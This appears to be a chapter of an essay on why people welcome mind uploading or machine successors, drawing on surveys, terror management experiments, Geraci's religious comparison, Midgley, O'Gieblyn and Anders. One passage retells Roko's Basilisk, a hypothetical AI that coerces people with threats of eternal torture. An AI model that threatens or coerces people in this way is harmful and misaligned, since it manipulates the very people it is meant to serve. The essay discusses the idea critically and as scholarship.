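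The link with science fiction may arise because stories make uploading seem familiar and acceptable, or because people who already like such ideas seek out the stories. The surveys cannot distinguish between these explanations.

In the last two samples, people who were more disgusted by sexual situations, such as overhearing strangers having sex, also approved of Henry less. Sensitivity to germs and dirt made no detectable difference, so people were probably not recoiling from the tiny machines in his blood. Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that some people may dislike treating a mind as an object. In one sample, they also varied whether Henry's mind went to a computer, an android, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee. This had no detectable effect either, although each version had only about 40 readers.

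The researchers measured fear of death in only one sample, the 221 library visitors. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of death anxiety was associated with 0.15 points more approval of uploading. When they added disgust to the analysis, the figure fell to 0.11 and was no longer statistically significant. The group's most direct evidence that fear of death makes people favour uploading is therefore fragile.

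Laakasuo and colleagues report that people who condemned suicide approved of Henry more, and infer that participants saw uploading as extending life rather than as dying. But they describe the suicide questionnaire as giving higher scores to people who accept suicide. If that description is right, people who accepted suicide were the ones who approved of Henry more.

In the 2021 study, Laakasuo and colleagues tested whether uploading appeals to ruthless people. Some AI safety researchers had worried that a selfish person might upload himself first and use his new abilities to dominate everyone else. Laakasuo and colleagues recruited 1,007 English speakers online and predicted, in a plan they published beforehand, that people with psychopathic traits would approve of Henry more. The link was weak, and it disappeared when they simplified their statistical model. They then tested Machiavellianism,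 a calculating and manipulative outlook, using statements such as "Most people can be manipulated." Machiavellianism and a willingness to harm one person to save several both predicted approval more reliably than psychopathic traits did.

The researchers turned to Machiavellianism only after their original prediction failed, so the result needs testing on new people. Manipulative people may also be less bothered by a scientist who ignores the rules, which would explain the result without involving power or death.

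### Belief in an afterlife and the feeling of mattering

The 2023 paper analyses further answers from the same 1,007 people. If uploading attracts people because it offers literal survival, those who already expect an afterlife should need it less, and on average they did approve of it less.

| What happens to the personality at death | People | Average approval (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| It ends | 298 | 4.58 |
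| Unsure | 369 | 4.21 |
| It survives in some form | 340 | 3.91 |

The differences are modest. Even the believers averaged close to 4, the midpoint of the scale, which is nearer to indifference than to outrage.

Laakasuo and colleagues also measured existential mattering, the feeling that one's own existence is significant in the larger scheme of things. Participants rated statements such as that their life matters even in so big a universe. Those who felt they mattered more tended to approve of Henry less, with a correlation of −0.19. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which here is about 4%. In the same sample, the correlation between sexual disgust and approval was −0.32, or about 10% of the variation.

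Laakasuo and colleagues use terror management theory to suggest why feeling that one matters is linked to condemning mind uploading. People who think their lives will leave a mark already have symbolic survival, so they have less need for literal survival. But they also point out that not needing something does not explain condemning it. People with good eyesight, for example, do not disapprove of glasses. Religious participants may have thought that Henry was committing suicide or taking a decision that belongs to God. People who feel that they matter may also tend to regard the human body as sacred.

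The study cannot show which explanation is right. Its analyses were exploratory, meaning that the researchers had not committed to them in advance, and did not include a measure of fear of death. Participants answered everything in one sitting, and a generally secular outlook could produce both disbelief in an afterlife and tolerance of Henry. Fear of death also may not be why people believe in an afterlife. The paper cites a 2021 review by Jonathan Jong that found the link between death anxiety and religious belief to be weak or absent.

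### Experiments on life extension

Experiments are better suited to showing causes. No experiments appear to have been done on uploading and fear of death. But the psychologist Uri Lifshin of Reichman University in Israel and several colleagues have run similar ones on indefinite life extension, medicine that would keep people from ageing.

In *Mortality salience, religiosity, and indefinite life extension* (Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues, 2018), some participants thought about their own death and others read an essay arguing that life extension was plausible. Among those who were not very religious, either task lowered belief in an afterlife and raised support for life extension, so they seemed to be replacing one form of literal survival with another.

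Vail, Soenke and colleagues (2020) tested 360 atheists in *Natural, But Not Supernatural, Literal Immortality Affirmation Attenuates Mortality Salience Effects*. Some read material supporting an afterlife and others read about medical life extension. A reminder of death made those who had read about an afterlife defend their secular worldview more strongly, but it did not have this effect on those who had read about life extension. The 2023 Helsinki paper cites this as evidence that the prospect of life extension reduces atheists' fear of death. But Vail and colleagues measured how strongly participants defended their views, and the link between that and fear rests only on terror management theory.

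In their 2024 experiment, Lifshin and colleagues tested for thoughts of death more directly. After writing about their own death, 110 American students read an article about life extension, consciousness after death or teleportation. They then completed word fragments, six of which could become words about death. COFF_ _, for example, can become COFFEE or COFFIN. Men who read about life extension produced an average of 1.58 death words, compared with 2.13 for those who read about teleportation and 2.65 for those who read about consciousness after death. Women's averages did not differ significantly between the articles.

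That fits earlier findings, summarised by Lifshin, Helm and colleagues in *Women Want the Heavens, Men Want the Earth*, that women usually view life extension less favourably than men do. But only 34 of the students were men, or about eleven for each article. The difference between life extension and teleportation, the neutral topic, was not statistically significant. So the article on the afterlife may have made men think about death more, and the one on life extension may have done nothing. How religious the students were made no detectable difference to the effect, although the researchers had expected life extension to work best for the less religious.

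Unlike the Helsinki studies, these experiments can help show whether the plausibility of life extension matters, because the researchers tried to change it. In the 2024 experiment, students read in an article that people under 30 might live for a thousand years. In *Will Life Extension Affect Our Social Judgments?*, Helm, Lifshin and colleagues compared plausible with implausible life extension and concluded that the plausible version makes people judge wrongdoers more harshly. Such experiments show what may happen when people come to believe in a way of escaping death, but not whether the idea can comfort someone who still thinks it impossible.

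### The failed replication

Much of this research depends on the claim that thinking about death makes people defend their worldview. In an experiment published in 1994, Greenberg and colleagues asked Americans to imagine either their own death or watching television, and then to judge one writer who praised the United States and another who criticised it. Those who had imagined their death favoured the patriotic writer more strongly.

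Klein, Cook and colleagues (2019), in *Many Labs 4*, repeated the experiment in 21 American laboratories with 2,220 participants. Some laboratories followed a procedure that the organisers had developed with several of the original researchers, while the others designed their own from the published description. Neither group reproduced the effect. In the project's final report, from 2022, the difference between people who had thought about death and people who had not was 0.07 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.17). A 2010 review by Burke and colleagues had found an average of about 0.82 across published experiments.

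Defenders of the theory replied in several ways. Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski pointed out that the project's plan had called for at least 40 people in each condition, and that some laboratories had fallen short. When they left those laboratories out, they found a significant effect. Some of the original researchers had also advised that the effect might appear only in white, American-born participants, or only in those who identified strongly with the United States. The laboratories also collected their data at an unusual time, in the months before and after Donald Trump's election in 2016. In a shorter account of the project, Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff (2019) accept that the political climate might matter and that their failure to find the effect does not prove that it isn't real.

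In *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues examined the dispute over which participants and laboratories to include. They analysed the data under 45 ways of selecting them, including those each side preferred. They used Bayesian statistics, which can distinguish evidence that an effect is absent from a lack of evidence. Most of the analyses gave evidence against the effect.

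The problem may extend beyond one experiment. Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025) corrected the published results for journals' tendency to print positive findings and estimated that the typical effect was close to zero. One of its methods assumes that the true effect is the same size in every study, which is unlikely.

*Registered Replication Report* (2025), which covers 3,447 people in 22 laboratories, found that reminders of death do bring death-related thoughts to mind, and that the effect is stronger when researchers test for it immediately than after a delay. This pattern fits poorly with terror management theory, which holds that people first push such thoughts away and that the thoughts return later.

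These doubts also apply to the life-extension experiments. Vail and colleagues used the same kind of reminder and outcome as Many Labs 4, and the other experiments also relied on reminders of death. A simpler explanation of uploading's appeal is that many people do not want to die. This may be true even if reminders of death have no effect on anyone's patriotism.

### Living on through others

Fear of one's own death explains much less of the appeal of replacement. If machines replace humanity without uploading anyone, everybody still dies, perhaps sooner, and survives only symbolically.

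In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the American philosopher Samuel Scheffler offers a different account of why people care about what comes after them. By "afterlife" he means the lives of other people after one's own death. He asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal old age, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. Scheffler thinks most people would be deeply distressed, even though their own lives would be no shorter, and would stop seeing the point of much that they do. A researcher looking for a cure for cancer might give up, since the cure could come too late to help anyone. He expects that many people would also lose heart for writing books or keeping up traditions, because part of valuing something is wanting it to last.

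The asteroid would also kill people's friends and children, which could account for the distress. Scheffler therefore borrows a second case from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which humanity has become infertile but nobody dies early. He thinks many activities would lose their point in this case too. People know that everyone now alive will die, yet they carry on quite cheerfully. If the absence of future people would shake them more, Scheffler concludes, then in some respects the existence of strangers not yet born matters more to them than their own survival.

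This is a conjecture about how people would react, and not all the philosophers who comment on it in the same book are convinced. Harry Frankfurt replies that music and friendship, for example, would keep their value even if nobody came after us. Susan Wolf points out that humanity will die out eventually, and asks why an earlier end should make life pointless if that does not.

Scheffler's view also differs from terror management theory, which holds that people want something of themselves to last. On his view, a nurse's work may make sense to her only if there will be future patients and nurses, even though none of them will have heard of her.

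Machine successors could take the place of future people in some activities but not others. Cancer research would have no patients left to help. Mathematics could continue if the machines cared about it. A language or a religion would need machines that spoke or practised it, since archived recordings would not be enough. If the machines are not conscious, they could preserve every symphony ever written, but nobody would enjoy them.

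In the infertile world, machine heirs might restore some people's sense of purpose, though probably not the cancer researcher's. The last two humans in Campbell's story also have no human future left to lose, so machines that carry on are better than nothing. People who believe that war or climate change will end humanity might find the same comfort in machines, even if they think the machines have only a small chance of outlasting it. But people who still expect human descendants have no such loss to make up for, and by Scheffler's reasoning they should dread being replaced, because it would take away the future people on whom much of what they value depends.

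## Religious patterns in machine futures

Many machine futures imagine survival in similar ways. A failing world gives way to a perfect one, people receive new bodies and the dead return. Fear of death may explain why people want to survive, but not why their visions are so alike. The American scholar of religion Robert Geraci traces the pattern to ancient Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world, and calls the machine futures that follow it Apocalyptic AI.

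### Geraci's comparison

An apocalypse was originally a text in which God reveals hidden things, often including how history will end. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) finds three main elements in the early Jewish and Christian examples: people feel alienated from the world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to live there in purified bodies. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) describes how the books of Moravec and Kurzweil repeat these elements, starting from a division of reality into a good part and a bad part.

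In 4 Ezra, a Jewish apocalypse from about AD 100, an angel says that God made two worlds, the present one and one to come. Moravec and Kurzweil instead divide mind from body. They think a person is a pattern in the brain, so a good enough copy of the pattern would be the same person. On this view, the mind is valuable and the body only holds it back.

Such a division makes people feel trapped on the wrong side. Moravec calls the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of a person's death. The narrator of 4 Ezra similarly complains that it would have been better if minds had never come from dust, because people die and know that they will.

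Both apocalyptic writing and visions of machine futures treat relief as certain to come, whatever anyone does. In 4 Ezra, God has already measured out the ages and will not act until the measure is full. Kurzweil relies on his "Law of Accelerating Returns", by which orderly systems such as human culture develop exponentially. Hugo de Garis suggests that the laws of physics may make supremely intelligent machines inevitable.

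People then enter the new world in new bodies. Paul tells the Corinthians that the dead will rise and that mortal bodies will become immortal. In 2 Baruch, another Jewish apocalypse written around the same time as 4 Ezra, the righteous become like angels and take any shape they wish. Kurzweil likewise expects uploaded people to do without physical bodies much of the time, since in a virtual environment "a virtual body will do just fine". He and Moravec also expect future minds to bring back the dead by simulating them in enough detail.

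Visions of machine futures also resemble the Book of Revelation in their order of events. In Revelation, Christ reigns on Earth for a thousand years before God replaces heaven and Earth with new ones. Geraci and Robinson see the same two stages in the belief that technology will first create a paradise on Earth and then overthrow biological life. Moravec's first stage is a "comfortable tribalism", which Geraci compares to the Garden of Eden, and uploading comes later.

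The match is weaker in other places. Revelation promises justice to people who have suffered for their faith, while Moravec's future has no last judgement. Paul hoped for a transformed body rather than freedom from the body. Geraci and Robinson note that the scholar Noreen Herzfeld found the promises of posthuman life at odds with most Christian hopes of transcendence. Some writers in the genre also depart from the pattern, such as the engineer Kevin Warwick, who expects people to keep their bodies and add computers to their brains.

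Geraci argues that these authors inherited a way of imagining salvation from their culture, and that it gives their books authority with readers who inherited it too. He does not say that they are secretly Christian. Almost all of them reject the God of the Bible, though Kurzweil calls his work a "spiritual quest". Geraci also admits that nobody could have predicted mind uploading by studying ancient Christianity.

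The religious pattern he describes may help explain why people hope for uploading, but it explains much less about why they enjoy stories of defeat. In an excerpt from a later book, published by ThePrint, he points out that Hollywood's "apocalyptic" films usually show the end of the world without the better one that believers expect to follow. A novel like *Colossus*, which ends with people under a machine's control, doesn't offer readers that better world either.

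### The comparison with Japan

If religion shapes what people hope for from machines, those hopes should differ between religious traditions. Geraci tests this by looking at Japan. In Shinto, sacred power, or *kami*, can be present in trees, rocks and manufactured objects as well as in gods. When Japanese factories introduced their first industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rites and workers offered flowers. In 1928 Makoto Nishimura built a golden automaton to celebrate Emperor Hirohito's accession, and it looked so much like a Buddhist sculpture that some people prayed to it.

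Writing from a Buddhist perspective, the roboticist Masahiro Mori similarly held that robots have the buddha-nature, meaning the potential to become a buddha. Geraci warns that this claim is weaker than it seems, because everything has the buddha-nature, and Mori doubts that anyone can be sure a robot will ever be conscious. Still, the idea gives robots a place in the same sacred order as people, and people don't have to leave their bodies to join them.

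The comparison shows that Western machine futures are not the only possible ones, but it is weaker evidence that Christianity produced the Western ones, because Japan and the United States differ in much besides religion. Few Japanese people call themselves Shintoists, and historians know very little about early Shinto, so it is risky to assume that an ancient attitude has survived unchanged. Merging with machines is also not a purely Western idea. In Masamune Shirow's manga *The Ghost in the Shell*, which began in 1989, a cyborg police officer fuses her mind with an artificial intelligence, though Shirow may have taken the idea from Western science fiction. Geraci himself says the comparison needs considerably more data.

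### A thousand years of sacred technology

Nearly nineteen centuries separate 4 Ezra from *Mind Children*, so Geraci's explanation needs an account of how the pattern got from one to the other. The historian David Noble had offered one in 1997 in *The Religion of Technology*, which begins in the ninth century, when Christians started to connect practical crafts with redemption, and continues to the twentieth. The central idea, according to a review by In Trust, *Visionaries fulfilling the divine plan, technology seen as opening the door to salvation*, is that Adam and Eve shared God's knowledge until they disobeyed him, and that science and technology could help people recover what they had lost.

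Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century monk, divided history into three ages and expected the last to be an age of the Holy Spirit. According to Kirkus Reviews, Christopher Columbus thought the Orinoco was one of the rivers of Paradise and expected the world to end within a century or so. Isaac Newton, Joseph Priestley and Michael Faraday also connected their science with the coming of God's kingdom. After Darwin, the religious goal became a secular search for perfection. In his chapter on AI, summarised in The Frailest Thing's *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code*, Noble finds that AI researchers were often fascinated by disembodied intelligence as a step towards personal immortality. He means the connection literally, writing that modern technology and religion "have evolved together".

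Metanexus' *Review of David F. Noble's "The Religion of Technology"* objects that horse collars, windmills and new glassmaking methods spread before Joachim developed his ideas. Noble could answer that he is explaining what people hoped technology would do for them, rather than why they invented each device. The reviewer also complains that Noble is short of evidence by the twentieth century, which is more damaging because people began to propose uploading then. Almost everyone in Newton's England was religious, so Newton's faith is little evidence of where a modern atheist got his hopes.

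### Midgley on why scientists write prophecies

The English philosopher Mary Midgley thought that some scientists write grand, comforting stories partly because scientists are supposed to distrust such stories. *The Idea of Salvation Through Science* (1992) argues that the authority of science is essentially moral, because people associate science with a special honesty, modesty and temperance, including the willingness to face a bleak world without making up cheerful stories.

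Midgley admired these virtues but thought they were mostly negative, because they help people decide which beliefs to give up but not what to live for. She compares someone who pursues economy of thought for its own sake to a miser who has nothing to save for. People still need some picture of the world as a whole and of their place in it. A scientist who regards that need as unscientific will not examine how he meets it, so "the indulgence is hidden under the counter". Eventually he expresses his picture of the world as prophecy, which he and his readers mistake for science.

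One of her examples is the biologist Edward O. Wilson. In the Book of Job, God humbles Job by asking whether he has explored the springs of the sea and seen the gates of death. Wilson replies on behalf of science that "we do know and we have told". He also recommends a mythology of scientific materialism, kept strong by "blind hopes" that humanity's next journey will be better than its last, although the austere ideal forbids blind hope.

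The physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler write that at what they call the Omega Point, life will control all matter in every possible universe and will have stored an infinite amount of information. They add in a footnote that a theologian might call life at that point omnipotent, omnipresent and omniscient. Freeman Dyson imagined humanity's descendants living as programs in clouds of cosmic dust and hibernating to save energy. Midgley asks what the stored information is for, since people store things to use them. She concludes that the real aim is to avoid death.

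The editorial *Pork Pie in the Sky*, about Mary Midgley's book *Science as Salvation*, describes her subject as the "last chapters" in which scientists turn from reasoning to myth. It reports that she also found an appetite for power in these chapters. She quotes, for example, Bernal's prediction in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* that people will not let the stars "continue in their own way" but will turn them into efficient heat engines.

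Bernal doesn't fit part of her argument well. She says that philosophers and scientists narrowed their idea of science in reaction to the wide-ranging Marxist and Freudian thinkers of the 1930s, and she counts Bernal among the scientists who were willing to discuss larger questions. But he published his vision in 1929, before that reaction could have discouraged him from speculating. The narrow ideal of science is older than the 1930s, though, so it may still have influenced him. Testing her explanation would require comparing scientists to see whether those who hold most strictly to that ideal are more likely to write prophecies. She instead offers a few striking authors, and acknowledges that most scientists don't write this way.

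Her account is more persuasive about readers. People who trust scientists to have given up wishful thinking will be less guarded when a scientist tells them they may live forever. They can enjoy a promise of salvation while thinking of themselves as realists.

### Losing a religion and reading Kurzweil

The American writer Meghan O'Gieblyn has described feeling this attraction herself. She grew up in an evangelical church and went to a Bible college. Her teachers there said that God decides who will be saved before anyone is born, she told WNYC Studios in *Salvation Through Technology?*. She could not accept a God who would make people suffer forever when they had no choice, and she left the faith. In *God in the Machine*, O'Gieblyn (2017) recalls reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 2006, in which Kurzweil promised that humanity would soon be able to "change the nature of mortality".

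Transhumanism gave her back much of what she had lost, including the resurrection, without requiring her to believe in God. She noticed only later how similar it was to Christianity. Her essay traces the word "transhuman" to an 1814 translation of Dante's *Paradiso*, where it describes how his body changes as he rises into heaven. She adds that since the Middle Ages a minority of Christians have thought that people could bring about the resurrection themselves.

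The notes to the interview *Meghan O'Gieblyn's Strange Journey into Transhumanism* (Redding and O'Gieblyn, 2017) describe losing one's faith as losing a story. In the Christian story, a believer lives at a point between the creation and the last judgement. Someone who stops believing has to get used to a history without a direction, and Kurzweil's books give it one again. O'Gieblyn also says there that people who were once deeply religious "never totally shake it". That would explain why the religious pattern can still attract someone who has rejected the doctrine.

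Hers is only one case, and she interpreted it years afterwards. In a 2016 survey of users of LessWrong, an online forum about rational thinking where people often discuss AI, 84% of those who answered a question about religion held no religious views, but only about 30% came from families without any. Many of those from religious families may have kept religious habits of thought. The figures don't show that religion led anyone to the forum, though, because plenty of atheists with no interest in AI also grew up in religious families.

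### Responding without the doctrine

Readers who never had a religion to lose may respond because they know the story from secular versions. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) divides it into six steps: a flawed world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. Anyone who has seen a film in which scientists divert an asteroid at the last moment knows most of these steps. The story can also make bad news easier to bear. A person who loses her job to a machine might find some comfort in seeing the loss as one of the trials before the utopia, even if she doubts that the utopia will arrive.

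A second possibility is that powerful machines arouse religious feelings directly. Geraci (2007), in *Robots and the Sacred in Science and Science Fiction*, observes that people in science fiction are both frightened of intelligent machines and drawn to them. The German theologian Rudolf Otto also described the experience of the holy, in 1917, as a mystery that terrifies and fascinates. Otto thought this feeling came before any doctrine about its object. If he was right, a person could feel it toward a machine without believing the machine is a god. But the feeling is hard to distinguish from ordinary awe, which psychologists can explain without religion.

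Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, gives a broader explanation in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*. He argues that people evolved religious patterns to cope with anxiety about life, death and the future, and that atheists fall back on them because they have the same anxieties. This competes with Geraci's explanation. If the patterns come from human nature, engineers could have arrived at them without inheriting anything from Christianity, and Japanese engineers should have arrived at much the same ones.

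Beth Singler, an anthropologist in Britain, also emphasises anxiety. According to Geraci and Robinson, she sees it at the root of both hope and fear about AI. She observed a hopeful group of up to 60 people, most of them young men, at a two-day transhumanist conference at a British university. One speaker said that technology could make people happier from birth and urged the audience to work on ending suffering, not just write journal articles about it. The organisers were looking for a single rule on which to base all ethical decisions, and they strongly denied Singler's suggestion that this sounded rather like a god.

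She studied despair on LessWrong, where a user called Roko had proposed what became known as Roko's Basilisk. In Epstein's retelling, a future superintelligent AI wants to help humanity and can help more the sooner it exists. To encourage people to build it, it tortures forever anyone who heard about it and did nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, banned the subject because it had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He added that this harm justified a ban even if the argument was wrong, as he hoped it was.

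Some users compared the Basilisk to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of eternal happiness or misery should outweigh anything at stake in this life. This may explain why the idea affected people who doubted it, since it could trouble anyone who couldn't rule it out. The same reasoning could make a small chance of being uploaded seem worth hoping for. But it is an unreliable guide to action, because one can just as easily imagine an AI that punishes people for helping to build it.

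Singler suggests that people may find it reassuring to think they know what the future holds, even if they expect it to be terrible.

Epstein expects readers to object that people who talk about machine gods are often joking, but he replies that some are quite serious. Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer, registered a church for the worship of AI, closed it in 2021 and announced its return in 2023. Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, told Epstein that the resurrection and the technological singularity are "the same thing" in his mind. Epstein's own teacher, the atheist rabbi Sherwin Wine, liked to joke that there is no God but that he had never said "there wouldn't be one in the future". The first two examples show that some people believe, but not what Wine's joke meant to those who laughed at it. People can laugh at a religious idea because it still attracts them or because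 it no longer does.

### Who thinks the end will be good

A survey published in March 2026 provides some evidence about ordinary people. In *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive...*, the psychologists Matthew Billet, Cindel White, Azim Shariff and Ara Norenzayan developed a 25-item questionnaire about how people imagine the end of the world. They tested it in six pilot studies with 2,079 people in Canada and the United States, then gave it to 1,409 Americans who were Catholic, mainline Protestant, evangelical Protestant, Jewish, Muslim or not religious.

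Each participant in the main survey also answered questions about one kind of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological (including AI). The researchers asked how severe the risk was, how much of it people would tolerate and whether they would support extreme action against it, such as martial law. The table draws on two accounts of the results, Petrova's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans and predict responses to existential hazards* (2026) and StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026).

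| Dimension | Question | People with higher scores |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | How soon will the end come? | saw risks as more severe and supported more extreme action |
| Human cause | Will people bring it about? | saw risks as more severe |
| Divine cause | Will God or another supernatural force bring it about? | supported less extreme action |
| Personal control | Can I influence what happens? | tolerated more risk and supported more extreme action |
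| Emotional tone | Will the end be good or bad? | tolerated more risk and supported more extreme action |

Nearly a third of the Americans surveyed expected the world to end in their lifetime. Billet explained in DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some people meant extinction, while others meant the collapse of civilisation or its transformation into a utopia.

Evangelical Protestants and Muslims were more likely than others to think the end would be good, because they expected something better to follow. Non-religious people gave very low scores on this question. Most people in every group agreed that humans would play a part in humanity's fate.

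People who looked forward to the end of the world also supported extreme action against global risks, which puzzled the researchers. StudyFinds reports that examples of such action included overthrowing the government. The link remained after accounting for religious fundamentalism and conspiracy thinking. Perhaps people who would welcome a great upheaval also like drastic measures, whatever their purpose.

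These results give the religious explanation mixed support. They fit the idea that people learn from religion to see the end of the world as the beginning of a better one. But Geraci's theory is mainly about people who no longer believe in God yet still hope for that better world, and the survey's non-religious participants, on the whole, did not share that hope. Transhumanists could still be an exception, since they are too few to affect the average. The questionnaire also had no questions about whether machines replacing humanity, or uploading people, would be a good ending. In the Helsinki studies, believers in an afterlife approved of uploading less, so it may compete with religious hope.

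The survey doesn't provide useful evidence about Japan either, because every religious participant belonged to a tradition with a final judgement. It would be more useful to ask people who have left a religion, and people who never had one, how they feel about uploading.

Expecting to live on after death may also make humanity's end easier to accept. *It's the End of the World and I Feel Fine* (2016) reports that people who firmly believed in an immortal soul were less resistant than others to an article predicting the end of humanity. Believers became more resistant to such predictions when the researchers prompted them to think about symbolic immortality. People who expect to survive as software might also accept humanity's end more calmly. The experiments did not test this, and it would apply only to people who really expect to be uploaded.

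### Likeness, descent and dismissal

Two stories can be alike even if neither came from the other. People everywhere suffer, die and wish they didn't, so probably more than one culture has imagined a world without death. Thelot's six steps also fit so many stories, including films about asteroids, that finding them in Kurzweil proves little about where he got them.

Geraci's best reply is that a general wish for a better life would not produce details such as the two-stage paradise and the return of the dead. Direct borrowing would be better evidence, and there is at least one clear case. Barrow and Tipler took the term "Omega Point" from Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest who believed that evolution was drawing all minds towards Christ. Moravec's exponential curves, however, have a simpler source in the history of computer hardware. The religious explanation is therefore strongest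 for the parts of these futures that promise salvation.

Critics sometimes use the comparison with religion to reject warnings about AI without examining them. Thelot concludes from the similarities that the warnings matter less for policy than as "an expression of repressed ancient anxieties". That doesn't follow, because a warning can resemble a prophecy and still be correct. Thelot also mentions a list of more than 200 failed predictions of the end of the world, which is a better argument. So many false alarms justify asking for good evidence before believing the next prediction, but they don't justify ignoring that evidence when someone provides it.

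The historian Matthew Gabriele, who studies medieval ideas about the end of the world, explains why the old record may be a poor guide. In Nautilus' *What Doomsday Prophecies Say About Us*, a 2026 interview about Billet's survey, he says people have always thought the end was coming, but the possibility of causing it themselves is new. Since the 1940s, people have had weapons that could destroy life on Earth. Geraci says the religious background of machine futures matters whether or not the predictions are accurate.

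### Whose salvation?

Syed Mustafa Ali, who teaches computing at the Open University in Britain, accepts that Apocalyptic AI has religious roots but thinks Geraci's account of them pays too little attention to race. In *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk," or the Entangled Apocalypticism of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he objects that Geraci's phrase "our traditionally religious concerns" presents the concerns of white Western Christians as everyone's. He found only two references to race in the works by Geraci that he consulted.

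Ali gives two main examples of what Geraci leaves out. Geraci writes that Apocalyptic AI seeks a body "purified" of its humanness, but does not mention skin, one of the main ways people assign each other to races. Geraci also discusses the war against the Antichrist without saying who people thought the Antichrist was. Joachim of Fiore identified him with Saladin, the Muslim ruler who captured Jerusalem in 1187. Joachim's ideas influenced Columbus, who hoped to take the city back. In Ali's view, Christian hopes for the end of the world were closely connected to war against Muslims and later to the conquest of the Americas, so a history of those hopes should not treat them as purely spiritual.

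Europeans once defined themselves as fully human and other peoples as less than human. Ali argues that as more people reject that ranking, transhumanism creates a new one in which white Westerners become more than human and everyone else is merely human. He calls the sense of threat behind this "White Crisis" and says it contributes to transhumanism but is not its only cause.

Geraci and Robinson welcomed the criticism of Geraci's work as a "powerful remonstrance" and agreed that the field needs critical race theory. Geraci later wrote in *Religion among Robots* that the study of religion itself "arose as a tool of empire".

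The historical part of Ali's argument is stronger than his account of present motives. He points out that the people involved are mostly white, Western and male, and Singler's conference fits this description. But the same is true of much of Western computing, so it doesn't show that racial anxiety draws them to these ideas. A survey could test whether white people who feel that their group is losing status are more attracted to transhumanism than those who don't. Ali's explanation also fits enhancement better than replacement, because if machines replace humanity altogether, white people lose their position along with everyone else.

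Thelot also raises the possibility that people would enter a digital heaven by paying for it, whereas in the Bible God decides who enters the kingdom, on grounds such as faith or righteousness. Thelot argues that mind uploading and escape to other planets are plans for a small elite, although their promoters present them as the future of humanity. Readers who imagine themselves among the saved may be assuming that they could afford a place.

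## Shame before our own machines

Religious hope makes uploading look like a way to leave a faulty world and receive a better body. The German philosopher Günther Anders (1902–1992) thought people could also be drawn to machines because of feeling inferior to them. In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (1956), he called this feeling Promethean shame, after the Titan in Greek myth who stole fire from the gods for humanity. He defined it as shame at the "humiliatingly high quality" of things people have made. Christopher John Müller's English translation, *The Obsolescence of the Human*, appeared in December 2025.

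Anders uses "obsolescence" to mean that people are out of date in a world they built, because they have stayed much as they were while their products have changed. He does not mean that machines will wipe people out. Pollman points out in *On the Asynchronicity of Günther Anders* that "antiquatedness" would be a more literal translation of Anders's title.

### The man who hid his hands

Anders starts with diary entries from his exile in California. On 11 March 1942 he toured a technology exhibition with a man he calls T. Whenever one of the more complicated machines started working, T. lowered his eyes, stopped talking and put his hands behind his back. Anders concluded that T. was ashamed to have brought tools as clumsy and outdated as his hands into the company of such precise machines.

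Anders writes that the modern Prometheus looks at his machines and asks, "Who am I, after all?" Anders thought T. was ashamed above all of his birth. Engineers calculate every detail of a machine, but T. came into the world through the ancient, haphazard process of conception and birth. The self-made man of the nineteenth century was proud to owe everything to himself, whereas T. wanted to be a product only because he thought products were better than people.

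Anders believed this kind of shame was new, but Butler had at least imagined it in 1872, with his "ardent soul" who regrets not having been born a steam engine.

The exhibition is weak evidence of shame, because Anders never reports asking T. what he felt. T. may have been bored or in awe. Like shame, awe can make people go quiet and feel small, but it doesn't make them feel that something is wrong with them.

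When Anders read these diary entries aloud, a listener objected that he had never seen this kind of shame. Anders replied that shame is hard to see because ashamed people hide, and may even hide the shame itself by acting indifferent or insolent. This is true of shame in general, but it makes his theory hard to test, because T.'s silence supports it and joking would have supported it too.

He also admitted that he was exaggerating. He thought people's feelings had not caught up with their machines and were still taking shape, so he had to enlarge them, as a microscope does, to make them visible. Political Theology Network's *Günther Anders as Prophet* defends this method, arguing that a prophet can see a danger before anyone can describe it precisely. But exaggerating a feeling does not show how many people have it.

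### Envy of precision and spare parts

An American air force instructor once told his cadets that a human being is a "faulty construction". Anders thought the remark, joking or not, showed that the instructor was judging people as if they were equipment. From the instructor's point of view, machines are adaptable and humans are rigid, the reverse of what people usually say, because engineers can redesign an aircraft every year while the pilot has much the same body as a cave dweller. The pilot therefore limits what the aircraft can do. Anders describes a modern Icarus who falls because his body fails, rather than because the wax in his wings melts as in the Greek myth. His wings could conquer the sky if he could throw himself off as ballast.

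Anders also compares humanity to a lame father who has to stay in bed while his talented children go out into the world, and who worries that he will ruin their careers. Moravec later used the same metaphor in *Mind Children*, but the parents in his version can be proud of their children. The image of machines as our children can evidently express either shame or pride.

Products have a second advantage in being replaceable. When a light bulb burns out, its owner screws in another of the same model, and in a sense the old bulb carries on. Anders makes the same point about the Nazi book burnings of 1933. The fires destroyed thousands of copies, but other copies survived and publishers could print more.

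People have no such spares. Anders recalls visiting a dying man in a Californian hospital, who asked whether the doctors could "preserve" him, as if he were fruit. The man complained that they had no "spare men" either, although there were spares for everything else. His last words to Anders were "Isn't it a shame?" Anders took this as proof that the man was ashamed of being perishable and unique. But in ordinary English the phrase means "Isn't it a pity?", which a dying man has good reason to say even if he doesn't feel inferior to replaceable products.

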